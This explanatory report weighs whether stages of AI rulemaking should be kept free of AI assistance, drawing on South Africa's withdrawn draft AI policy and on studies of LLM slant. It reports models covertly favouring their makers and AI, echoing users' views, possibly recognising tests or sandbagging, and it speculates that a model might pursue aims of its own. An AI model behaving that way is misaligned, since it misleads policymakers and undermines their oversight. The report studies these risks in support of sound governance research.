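# Reserving the Analysis of AI Regulation for Humans: Feasibility and Cost

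## How AI rules are made and what a human-only restriction would change

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help write rules on AI. Some critics propose that only people should carry out certain steps in making or judging these rules. They worry most that AI systems, or the companies behind them, could skew the rules that bind them. A reserved stage is a step that people must carry out without AI assistance. The rules include statutes, which parliaments pass; regulations, which agencies issue under those statutes; and national policies, which set the direction for both.

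South Africa published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it sixteen days later, probably because of an AI tool's mistakes. Cabinet had approved the draft, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had put it in the Government Gazette for public comment until 10 June. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists among the draft's plans a national commission, a regulator, an ethics board and an ombudsperson for AI, and an "AI insurance superfund" to compensate people where liability was unclear. The draft also called for human oversight of AI.

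For News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), reporters checked all 67 references in the draft policy and found that at least six do not exist. One cited an "AI Policy Journal" that they could find no trace of. Others cited invented articles in real journals, whose editors denied publishing them. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said the journal had never published anyone with the first author's surname. The false references most likely came from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM can produce a citation that looks right in every detail but refers to a work that does not exist, an error called a hallucination.

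The department at first spoke of "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's substance. The minister, Solly Malatsi, was harsher when he withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to the government news agency SAnews, in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure had compromised the draft's integrity, and that the most plausible explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. A Gazette notice of 12 June, which ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reproduces, made the withdrawal formal. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, the new version should reach Cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that.

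### The stages of making a rule

Procedures differ from country to country, and a statute travels by another road than an agency regulation. Most rules nevertheless pass through some version of these stages:

1. Defining the problem: officials decide what harm or gap calls for action, and whether it calls for a rule at all.
2. Gathering evidence: they collect studies, data, expert opinion and the experience of other countries.
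3. Comparing options: they set out the courses open to the government, including doing nothing, and weigh them against each other.
4. Impact assessment: analysts write a document, also called an impact assessment, that estimates the costs, benefits and risks of the proposed rule and its alternatives.
5. Drafting: lawyers and policy staff turn the preferred option into text.
6. Analysing public comments: staff read the submissions that people and organisations send in on the proposal, which the authority may have a legal duty to consider.
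7. Final decision: a minister, an agency head or a legislature adopts the rule, changes it or drops it.
8. Later review: officials look at how the rule has worked and decide whether to keep it.

The South African draft had passed quality assurance, received Cabinet approval and reached the comment stage before outsiders exposed its false references.

AI can be used at each of these points. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, goes through the US process and lists uses that agencies have tried or enthusiasts have suggested. An LLM could sort petitions from the public to find subjects for new rules, draft a cost-benefit analysis, group comments by topic or search old regulations for outdated provisions. Some uses predate ChatGPT. In 2016, the Food and Drug Administration used AI to search reports of harmful drug reactions for unnoticed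 links. The Transportation Department now plans to draft whole regulations with Google's Gemini.

### AI in the making of AI policy

Politicians have used AI to work on AI policy almost since ChatGPT appeared. On 26 January 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2023) published the prompt and the resolution in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence*. Lieu had told ChatGPT to write as if it were him and draft a resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI. According to TIME, he did not need to edit the text.

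The resolution would have regulated nothing, and Lieu was open about how he had produced it. Its first clause lists higher productivity, better health care and help with the world's most pressing problems as benefits. The text mentions risks only in general terms, as something to minimise, and names no particular harm. In a newspaper article that same week, Lieu had warned that unregulated AI could push society towards a "dystopian future". One text is not enough to tell whether this contrast reflects the model's bias in favour of AI or just Lieu's request for a general expression of support, since resolutions of that sort are usually bland.

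A year later, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona legislature, used ChatGPT to draft part of a measure with more force, a bill on political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

The British example involves advice rather than drafting. Peter Kyle, then the UK secretary of state for science, innovation and technology and the minister responsible for AI, asked ChatGPT why small and medium businesses had been slow to adopt AI. The exchange became public after the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker requested Kyle's chatbot records under freedom of information law and wrote about them in *New Scientist*. ChatGPT listed ten barriers, according to *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025). The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* quotes some of them, including low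 awareness, "regulatory and ethical concerns" and a lack of government support. A government spokesperson said such use did not replace the advice Kyle received from officials.

Kyle's question belongs to the first stage of rulemaking, where a government decides what the problem is. It assumed that slow adoption was a problem, and ChatGPT's answer offered regulation as one of the causes. *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*, an article in the journalists' newsletter London Freelance, asked whether the minister should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was asking ChatGPT how to widen the market for products like ChatGPT. The article conceded that the chatbot was right about one barrier, the burden of data protection law. Advice can be accurate and still steer its reader, but the records do not show that this answer changed any policy.

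Cases like these become public when a politician boasts or a journalist asks. Staff use AI more widely, mostly out of public view. According to the newsletter *A State of the Art Welcome*, a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in the US put AI use among legislative staff at 20% in 2024 and 44% in 2025, while the number of legislatures with a formal AI policy stayed flat. The figures include only use that staff were willing to admit, and they cover all kinds of legislative work, so they don't show how many staff use AI to work on AI rules.

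### Restriction, disclosure and human approval

People often confuse three kinds of safeguard in public debate. A restriction keeps AI out of a stage of rulemaking. A disclosure duty lets officials use AI as they like, provided they tell readers they used it. An approval requirement lets AI do the work, provided a person accepts responsibility for the result.

An economist might have to assess a proposed rule requiring developers to test large AI models for safety before release. Under a disclosure duty, she may have an LLM write the impact assessment but must say so on the first page. Under an approval requirement, the LLM may still write it, but she must read, correct and sign it. Under a human-only restriction, she works from the studies and data herself and decides from the start which costs to count and which harms to take seriously.

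The practical difference is that an official who approves a machine's draft sees the machine's framing before forming her own view. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Skerry argues that a checker has to confirm every item in an AI-built record and also find out what the tool left out. She expects that doing this properly would take longer than having experts build the record in the first place. She offers no measurements for that claim, and it must depend heavily on the task. But even if checking were faster, a checker could not find missing studies by rereading the ones in the record.

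Legislators have so far mostly chosen the two milder instruments. The REAL Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. The U.S. Congress' *Leveraging AI to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Office of Management and Budget use an AI system every year to search federal regulations for redundant or outdated provisions. In the 2026 House version, FedScoop reports, the agency concerned would decide what to do about each provision the system flagged. This is the standard form of human approval, and the AI system selects which provisions the agency considers.

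A restriction needs a stricter definition of AI assistance than the other two do. AI assistance means any use of an AI system that a given restriction counts as help with the work, so the restriction's designers have to choose what to include. They might include summarising but not spell-checking. Office software complicates the choice because it now contains embedded AI features, such as email summaries or generated answers above search results, that can help an analyst who hasn't asked for help. Analysts may also use AI-shaped sources, which are documents, comments or datasets whose wording, selection of facts or conclusions AI influenced before the analyst received them. Anyone who relied on the South African draft between 10 and 26 April was probably using such a source, even if they had never used a chatbot.

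Enforcing the restriction would also be difficult because a finished document seldom shows how it was produced. An authority could require analysts to sign an attestation that they used no prohibited AI assistance, but this would depend on their honesty. It could also run the text through an AI-text detector, though such software can only estimate whether an LLM wrote or heavily edited a passage.

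### Who has proposed restrictions

No government appears to have reserved the analysis of AI rules for people. McQue writes in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws of any kind or require a human to draft them. Existing proposals address lawmaking in general, and most would impose much weaker restrictions than reserving a stage of the process for people.

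Public Citizen takes the broadest position. It opposes US federal agencies using AI at any stage of rulemaking, on any subject, arguing that LLMs invent facts, lack expertise and cannot make the value judgements that rules involve. Its demand covers only agencies, so members of the public could still use AI to write their comments. Public Citizen does not expect to win this argument, so its memo also lists demands in case agencies use AI anyway: disclosure of which system they used and how, testing before deployment, human verification, and compliance with the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how US agencies make rules.

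That statute may already limit how agencies use LLMs. It requires them to publish proposals, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Lawyers at Governing for Impact, whom Skerry quotes, argue that on a plausible reading it also requires some substantive human involvement, which would stop an agency from outsourcing a rule entirely. Even if courts agreed, an agency could comply by having officials work closely with an LLM throughout, so the limit would be much weaker than reserving a stage for humans.

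Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then the voters' approval. A law that broke the rule would be invalid. Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI for research and for compiling, comparing and summarising laws, so the amendment would allow AI in much of the analysis that a human-only restriction would reserve for people. She did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human judgement in a given law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that legislation against AI use must be precise about "what it is that can't be used by whom".

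The European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members not to substitute AI for the legislative process and said that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision, according to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. The warning did not include a ban, and she accepted that AI can help draft amendments. The closest thing to an existing prohibition is in the internal rules of legislative offices. Slides from the 2024 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) include "Prohibit use of AI tools" among the policies of US legislative offices. Such a ban covers all of an office's work, not just its work on AI rules.

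Some officials and critics want government to use AI more. McQue reports that Glenn Youngkin, as governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use an AI product from the company Vulcan Technologies in a drive to cut regulation by a third. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, report critics' view that politicians cannot grasp how fast AI is changing if they never use it. This is a fair objection to a total ban, but a weaker one to reserving a single stage for humans, since an official could use AI for other work, learn what it does well and badly, and still write one assessment without it.

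### Unchecked error and slant

South Africa's withdrawal is a weak argument for keeping AI out of AI policy, because the false references were errors that outsiders could confirm with a search engine, and several did. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three of them and concluded that they did not exist. He then asked an AI tool about the same three, and it gave the same answer. A ban on AI would have prevented the mistake if the drafters had obeyed it, but so would a routine check of the 67 references, which AI could have helped with.

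Malatsi drew the same lesson. African Business' *South Africa’s AI policy withdrawn after AI-generated citations found* quotes a broadcast interview in which he blamed a lack of robust oversight and a failure to verify sources, and promised stricter review of the next draft. By September he was blunter, and Whitehead (2026) used his words as a headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The case supports a duty to verify, with evidence from government practice. It also shows how far an unverified document can get through government when each office assumes that another has checked it.

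The main argument for reserving stages of rule-making for humans is the risk of slant, which is a systematic lean in advice or analysis, in any direction, rather than a random error. Suppose an LLM drafts an assessment of a licensing scheme for AI developers. It itemises the compliance costs, describes the harms that licences might prevent as uncertain, and leaves the strictest option out of the comparison. Every sentence may be true and every reference real, so a checker going line by line would pass it, and the minister would receive a document that made licensing look worse than it is. A model could equally lean the other way and exaggerate the dangers. Either slant would be harder to find than a citation to a nonexistent journal.

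Slant would matter more in AI policy than in, say, fisheries policy because the companies that shape the models have a direct stake in the outcome. Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House of Representatives who uses LLMs regularly, told McQue that she worries about a company subtly steering the models that legislators use for drafting. As a rough test, she had also asked a model about the harms AI might cause, and was "kind of surprised" when it supplied data that counted against AI. Her experience is some evidence against the crudest kind of steering but little evidence about subtler kinds, since a model could answer a direct question about harms frankly and still give them little weight when assessing something else.

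Lawmaking involved slanted drafts before AI. Staff write much of what legislators introduce, and lobbyists supply text that legislators sometimes adopt with few changes. Reserving a stage of analysis for humans would remove one possible source of slant but leave these older ones in place. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that AI might even reduce human mistakes and prejudices. AI differs from the older sources partly because a lobbyist's draft usually comes from a known sender, and partly because of scale. If a ministry, its consultants and the organisations that comment on its proposal all use the same few models, they may all repeat the same mistake or slant, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

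Verification cannot easily catch this, but comparing analyses done with and without AI might. Coglianese suggested to McQue that trained people and LLMs could each look for errors in the same draft legislation, and the results could then be compared. Parallel analysis applies this idea to a whole assessment. One group does the assessment without AI, another does it with AI, and the authority studies where the two differ. The method needs at least one version produced without AI, which a stage reserved for humans could supply. Whether it is worth the effort depends on how biased the models that governments use are, and in whose favour, and six invented references in a bibliography are not evidence either way.

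## What the restriction is meant to guard against

The argument for reserving a stage of AI rulemaking for people has four premises:

1. LLMs can have a slant on questions about AI.
2. Analysts who use LLMs adopt part of the slant.
3. Ordinary review misses it.
4. The same slant recurs across many offices.

The argument for the restriction depends on four claims: the model is slanted, analysts adopt its slant, reviewers fail to correct it, and different offices pick up the same slant. A slanted model does little harm if analysts disregard it or reviewers correct it, and if every office picked up a different slant, the errors would partly cancel out. Most of the evidence comes from tests of models and from psychology experiments, and very little comes from studies of people writing rules.

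### Tests for slant

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat the companies that made them leniently. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and from links on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They combined the stories with 25 prompt templates that resemble what a user might type, such as a request for a summary or a question about whether to cancel a subscription. Three models from each company, 21 in all, answered the prompts, and other LLMs scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

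A simple average of the scores would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models give more favourable answers about every company. The researchers therefore adjusted for the model, the story, the template and the scoring LLM. They then measured how much more favourably a company's models still treated their own company, which they call partiality. Partiality would be 1 if the models always gave the most favourable possible answers about their own company and the least favourable about the others, and 0 if they treated all companies alike.

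| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The study found partiality in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The effects look small on a scale that runs to 1, but no usable model could come near 1. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest and most capable models were the least partial. Models may be getting fairer, or the newer ones may be better at recognising a test and behave differently during it. Finke and Casper also allow that this pattern could be a coincidence.

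In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied a broader problem, in which a model's own values influence an answer against the user's wishes. They call this value leakage, and describe it as covert if the model does not disclose the influence. To detect leakage, they changed a detail that should not matter and compared large numbers of answers. In their AI Bubble test, a user mentions a possible investment in a named AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT model was neutral, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

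The AGI Tweet test mostly rules out the explanation that the models took the question to be about that particular investment, which would have made the company's name relevant. In this test, the user shares a tweet arguing that LLMs will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with LLMs. The tweet only tags a company at the end. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher probabilities when the tag was Anthropic's, and Gemini again leaned against Google.

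In the test most like policy work, the user asked only for research papers that bear on a choice between staying in an interesting job at one AI company and taking a better-paid but duller one at another. One such paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper in terms more favourable to taking the offer when it came from Anthropic. The paper exists and is relevant, so checking the references would not expose the skew. An official who asked for studies on the licensing of AI developers could get a similarly skewed list.

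Betley and colleagues caution that the biases they found are often small and that they did not test high-stakes tasks. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results probably make Claude look worse than its competitors. A neutral result doesn't prove that a model keeps its values out of its answers, since the model may have no preference about that outcome. When users asked GPT-5.5 to pick a leisure activity at random, for example, its choices correlated strongly (0.82) with the preferences it had stated elsewhere.

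A model could be neutral about its maker and still favour AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models for this bias. They first asked for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Because recommending AI might be good advice, they also tested the models on questions with a recorded answer. They took 1,002 AI jobs from US government records and matched them with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

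The researchers then exchanged the job titles within 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, whereas the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The researchers had to exchange whole titles rather than add or remove the word "AI", so other differences between the titles may have contributed. In another experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials computing programmes had awarded. The models overestimated AI programmes by about 28% relative to related ones such as computer science, so a general bias towards technology is a less likely explanation. All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both the salary and the degree estimates.

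The studies disagree about which companies' models favour their maker. Finke and Casper found a small effect for OpenAI, and Betley and colleagues found almost none. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models rank AI products and compared the rankings with performance benchmarks. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high on average, and OpenAI's models did this the most. How much a model favours its maker evidently depends on the task, so a ministry could not find a neutral model by consulting a published ranking of models by bias.

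### How close the tests come to rulemaking

None of these studies had a model assess a draft AI rule, but two of the 25 templates that Finke and Casper used concern regulation. One is about whether the story is a reason to regulate the company more, and the other is about how regulators might respond. Their main estimates pool all the templates, so they don't isolate the answers about regulation. They quote one striking answer, which DeepSeek V4 Pro generated in response to a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data: "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." They selected the example because it was extreme, and a fair-minded analyst might have said the same.

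The salary results are more directly relevant to impact assessments, which often estimate effects on jobs and wages. If an LLM overestimates the value of AI jobs, a rule that slows AI hiring will look more expensive than it is. Nobody seems to have tested this inference from one task to another.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, come nearest to a direct test. They note that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial LLMs to interpret and even score AI legislation. They built a scoring system for AI policies from 91 existing policies and interviews with 24 experts, and compared commercial LLMs with it. But the scores measure how relevant a proposal is to goals such as national security or civil rights, not whether the proposal is good. An LLM could score every bill correctly and still exaggerate the cost of the strict ones.

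Another study covers public policy in general. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) first made six models choose sides on 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. In fresh conversations, they posed as users who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. On policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 and Ministral mostly supported whichever side the user already leaned towards. Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. An LLM could therefore repeat an official's own prejudice back to her as apparently independent analysis. A human-only stage would guard against this too, although it would not remove the prejudice.

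The evidence does not establish whether a model's slant would favour or oppose AI rules. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the models it tested mostly opposed liberal economic policy, which gives some reason to expect sympathy for regulation. A model that favoured its maker would not always oppose rules. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Anthropic first raised concerns about the bill and later gave it cautious support. A model that favoured its maker might also make a rule look better if the rule hurt competitors more than the maker.

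A direct test would ask models to assess the same licensing scheme twice, once for AI developers and once for another group, such as makers of medical devices, and compare the costs, harms and alternatives they list. No published study appears to have done this. It is well established that models can give slanted answers to questions about AI, but it is still only a reasonable suspicion that they slant their assessments of AI rules.

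### Influence on the analyst

Several experiments have tested whether slanted AI output changes people's minds. In two of them, with 2,582 participants in total, people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that offered biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Gmail and Google Docs already contain such assistants, as Sterling Williams-Ceci, a Cornell doctoral student who worked on the study, pointed out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. An analyst who writes every argument herself could therefore still be influenced in this way.

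Reading AI-written text can have a similar effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this with 2,004 people, who saw mock search results with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and support for policies closer to the summary's stance. Placing it at the top of the page strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on policy support.

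People who form a view before consulting an AI may still be swayed by it. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. But judging faces in a laboratory is very different from assessing a rule, and it can be sensible to reconsider when a second opinion differs.

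All these experiments probably overstate the risk for a ministry. The researchers deliberately exposed people to slanted material, whereas the slant in ordinary models is often weak. Pradhan and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect from normal conversation with an LLM. Policy analysts also know their subject, spend weeks on an assessment and have colleagues who argue with them. But analysts are usually short of time, and no experiment has measured how much their expertise protects them.

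How much of an LLM's slant reaches the published analysis also depends on the type of slant. Suppose an LLM overstates a rule's compliance costs by 10% and the analyst corrects two-thirds of the error. The published figure will be about 3% too high, which is well within the uncertainty of most such estimates. But if the LLM leaves out the strictest option and the analyst doesn't think of it herself, her analysis will leave it out too.

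### What reviewers can see

The studies found bias only by comparing many answers, but a reviewer usually has just one document. Betley and colleagues could estimate what share of a model's answers were biased, but could not tell whether any particular answer was. Finke and Casper write that normal interaction with the models would not have revealed the bias.

Models seldom warn the reviewer of possible bias. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, models that criticised a user's position did not mention having a view of their own in 85% of cases. Claude is a partial exception, as Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes told users that Anthropic had made it and that they should read its analysis of the company sceptically. In the AI Bubble test, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate. An analyst might reasonably infer from such a remark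 that the model had corrected for the problem.

A vendor's own tests may not settle the matter either. In a common test of political neutrality, a model argues each side of an issue and the tester checks whether both arguments are equally good. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues studied could do this almost perfectly, with hardly a trace of their own position, but several steered users when giving advice on the same questions.

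However, proofreading is only part of government review. Other ministries object to proposals, companies and campaigners send in public comments, and courts may ask for reasons. An advocacy group that wanted a licensing scheme would notice if the assessment left it out. Slant is much more likely to survive in work that outsiders never see, such as a briefing for a minister or an early note on whether a problem deserves a rule. Reviewers may also get worse at finding slant over time. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists the loss of analytical and drafting skills among the risks for policymakers who rely on LLMs, but does not measure it.

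### The same slant in many offices

Every copy of a model has the same bias, and those copies could be widely used. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Parent and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 74% of public servants said they used AI at work. That figure covers every kind of use and doesn't show how many of them use the same model or use AI to analyse policy.

A model's bias towards the company that made it would recur only among offices that buy from that company. If the ministry used Claude and its consultants used Gemini, their biases would differ, and comparing the two analyses might reveal them. Bias in favour of AI is more likely to recur across offices, because all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested showed it, so buying from several vendors would not remove it.

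Models from different countries can also agree closely on questions unrelated to AI. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The allocations of Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, correlated at 0.99 for Spain. Both models could be right, or they could share an error. But the six models in *Advising or Convincing?* handled policy questions very differently, so shared slant is a risk on some questions, not all.

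### Accident, vendor influence and a model's own aims

A model can become biased without anyone intending it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that much of the text used in training associates AI with growth and promise, and that further training on human ratings may reward answers that sound ambitious. Betley and colleagues propose that models learn to weigh certain values against a user's instructions, for instance when they refuse a harmful request, and then apply those values where they only distort the answer. They also point to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Its discussion of the company's mission and commercial success may have taught the models to favour Anthropic, even though the document also tells them not to privilege the company's interests. When competing companies' models share a bias, accident is the simplest explanation.

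A vendor could also introduce a slant deliberately. Finke and Casper recount a case of interference with a model's answers on another subject. In 2025, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that a change to Grok's standing instructions had excluded sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A model's visible reasoning can sometimes reveal explicit directives, as Chang, Weener and colleagues discuss in *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025). A slant that a vendor had trained into the model would be harder to find. However, large vendors have reasons for restraint because more people scrutinise their models, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out. There appears to be no public evidence that a vendor has adjusted a model to influence an AI rule.

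The most speculative possibility is that a model pursues aims of its own. A model that knows which company made it might treat that company's reputation, or weak regulation of AI, as useful for its own survival or influence. Finke and Casper hypothesize that a model might protect a company's reputation for such reasons, but their data cannot confirm or exclude it. Betley and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which a model's values lead it to underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, and did not find it in current models. That is only mildly reassuring, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Two of the Claude models in the *Corporate Loyalty* study sometimes remarked that a news story looked like a test.

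Outside researchers cannot yet separate these causes, because all three could produce the same answers. The right safeguard depends on the cause. An office can measure an accidental bias and correct for it. A dishonest vendor could confine the slant to a few subjects or customers so that general tests found nothing, but a competitor's model would probably not share it. If models pursued aims of their own, even a competitor's model might lean the same way, since AI rules tend to apply to all of them. The best argument for a restriction is that people working without AI would avoid all three problems without needing to know which one they faced, provided that their sources were also free of AI influence. But accidental bias has the most evidence behind it, and milder safeguards work better against it than against the other two causes.

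### Human analysts are biased too

Reserving a stage for people would leave it to officials whom the industry already lobbies. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in US AI policy. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation towards private gain at the expense of public welfare. The experts worried mainly about missing rules, weak rules and rules that overemphasise some goals. In 15 of the interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems get attention, as a channel for industry influence. They named advocacy in 13 interviews, the capture of academic research in 10, and the management of information that reaches policymakers in nine. The industry's social status and its influence on the media each came up in seven.

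These numbers count opinions and don't measure how much influence the industry has. Companies could use all of these channels on an analyst who had never used an LLM. A biased LLM could make the problem worse by affecting which issues an official notices and what information she receives, without a lobbyist contacting her.

A restriction might even increase the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society so that policymakers depend less on companies for it. If a small team had to assess a complicated AI rule without AI or extra staff, it might rely more on analyses from companies, some of them produced with AI. The outcome would depend on resources at least as much as on the ban, so a restriction that came with time and training could have the opposite effect and preserve expertise that officials might otherwise lose.

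The three bias studies also did not have officials estimate the same salaries or discuss the same scandals, so they cannot show that LLMs are more slanted than the people who would replace them. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey in which LLMs expressed more positive attitudes to AGI than humans did. But survey answers are weak evidence about the quality of an impact assessment, and an official who hopes to work for an AI company later may have a stronger incentive to slant one than any model does.

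AI can also help expose human bias. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) describes a system in which several LLM agents examine Dutch policy-style sentences and another decides whether the wording is biased. The system looks for prohibited terms, and for stereotyping, exclusion or prejudice directed at a social group. Noticing that an assessment has undervalued a safety benefit is a different task, but LLMs might learn to do that too. The authority could use such checks and still keep a human-only stage by running them after the analysts have finished. However, the analysts would then have to decide which of the LLM's objections to accept, and a slanted model could influence the assessment at that point.

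## Choosing which stages to keep free of AI

Reserving every stage of work on an AI rule for people would give the most protection against slant but also cost the most. An authority that can spare people for only some stages has to rank the stages. Six criteria can help, and one imaginary rule can illustrate them all. It requires developers of large AI models to report serious incidents to a regulator, such as criminals using a model to break into a hospital's computers.

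### Six criteria

The more value judgement a stage involves, the stronger the case for reserving it for humans, because nobody can test a model's answer against a correct one. For example, whether developers should also report near misses depends on how much of their time an early warning is worth, and no dataset contains the answer. Converting reporting hours into wage costs, by contrast, is mostly arithmetic.

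Stages also differ in how much they determine what comes later. For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues used LLMs to match the provisions of proposed US federal rules with those of final ones. In the 6,954 rulemakings with both texts, about 57% of the proposed provisions survived, most of them unchanged, and about 44% of the final provisions were new. A proposal therefore settles much of a rule, but far from all of it. The share of a proposal that survives may be lower, because *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) cites a study that found that only one-third of proposed obligations do. Neither count includes the options that officials dropped before they published anything. The choice of evidence can narrow a rule just as early. The US Environmental Protection Agency already uses machine learning to rank scientific literature when it revises air quality standards, according to the National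 Law Review. A study near the bottom of the ranking may never reach an analyst.

The third criterion is how easily someone can check the output. Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use an LLM where checking its work takes about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can tell whether an LLM has read one court case correctly, but would struggle to confirm its conclusion that a rule fits all relevant precedent. Likewise, an analyst of the incident rule could check a summary of one foreign reporting scheme, but would find it harder to check whether a list of such schemes is complete.

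AI companies would gain more from a slant in the AI's work at some stages than at others. If the rule covered only incidents that cause physical injury, developers would have far fewer to report, but a slant in the instructions on where to send the form would gain them nothing. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objects that SweetREX, a US government rulemaking tool, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government probably doesn't fully know how the model was trained. If SweetREX were used for the incident rule, Google would supply the model and also have to follow the rule.

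Errors are easier to reverse at some stages than at others. The public can object to a mistake in a proposal, whereas changing a final rule usually takes another rulemaking. A mistake in defining the problem can be the hardest to reverse if it leads officials to conclude that no rule is needed, because the public then has no proposal to object to.

Of the six factors, only the amount of text that people must read counts against reserving a stage. A US proposal on refunds for late baggage drew about 29 comments, which one person could read in a few days. A 2017 proposal on internet regulation drew about 25 million, many of them copies of the same few letters. Simple text-matching software can group the copies without an LLM, but that can still leave thousands of distinct comments to read.

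### Tests of AI on regulatory work

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Connor Raso (2025) tested whether an LLM could write a usable first draft of a final rule. He gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Transportation Department's baggage proposal and all the substantive comments, then compared its draft with the rule the department adopted. This was an early test and is now mainly of historical interest.

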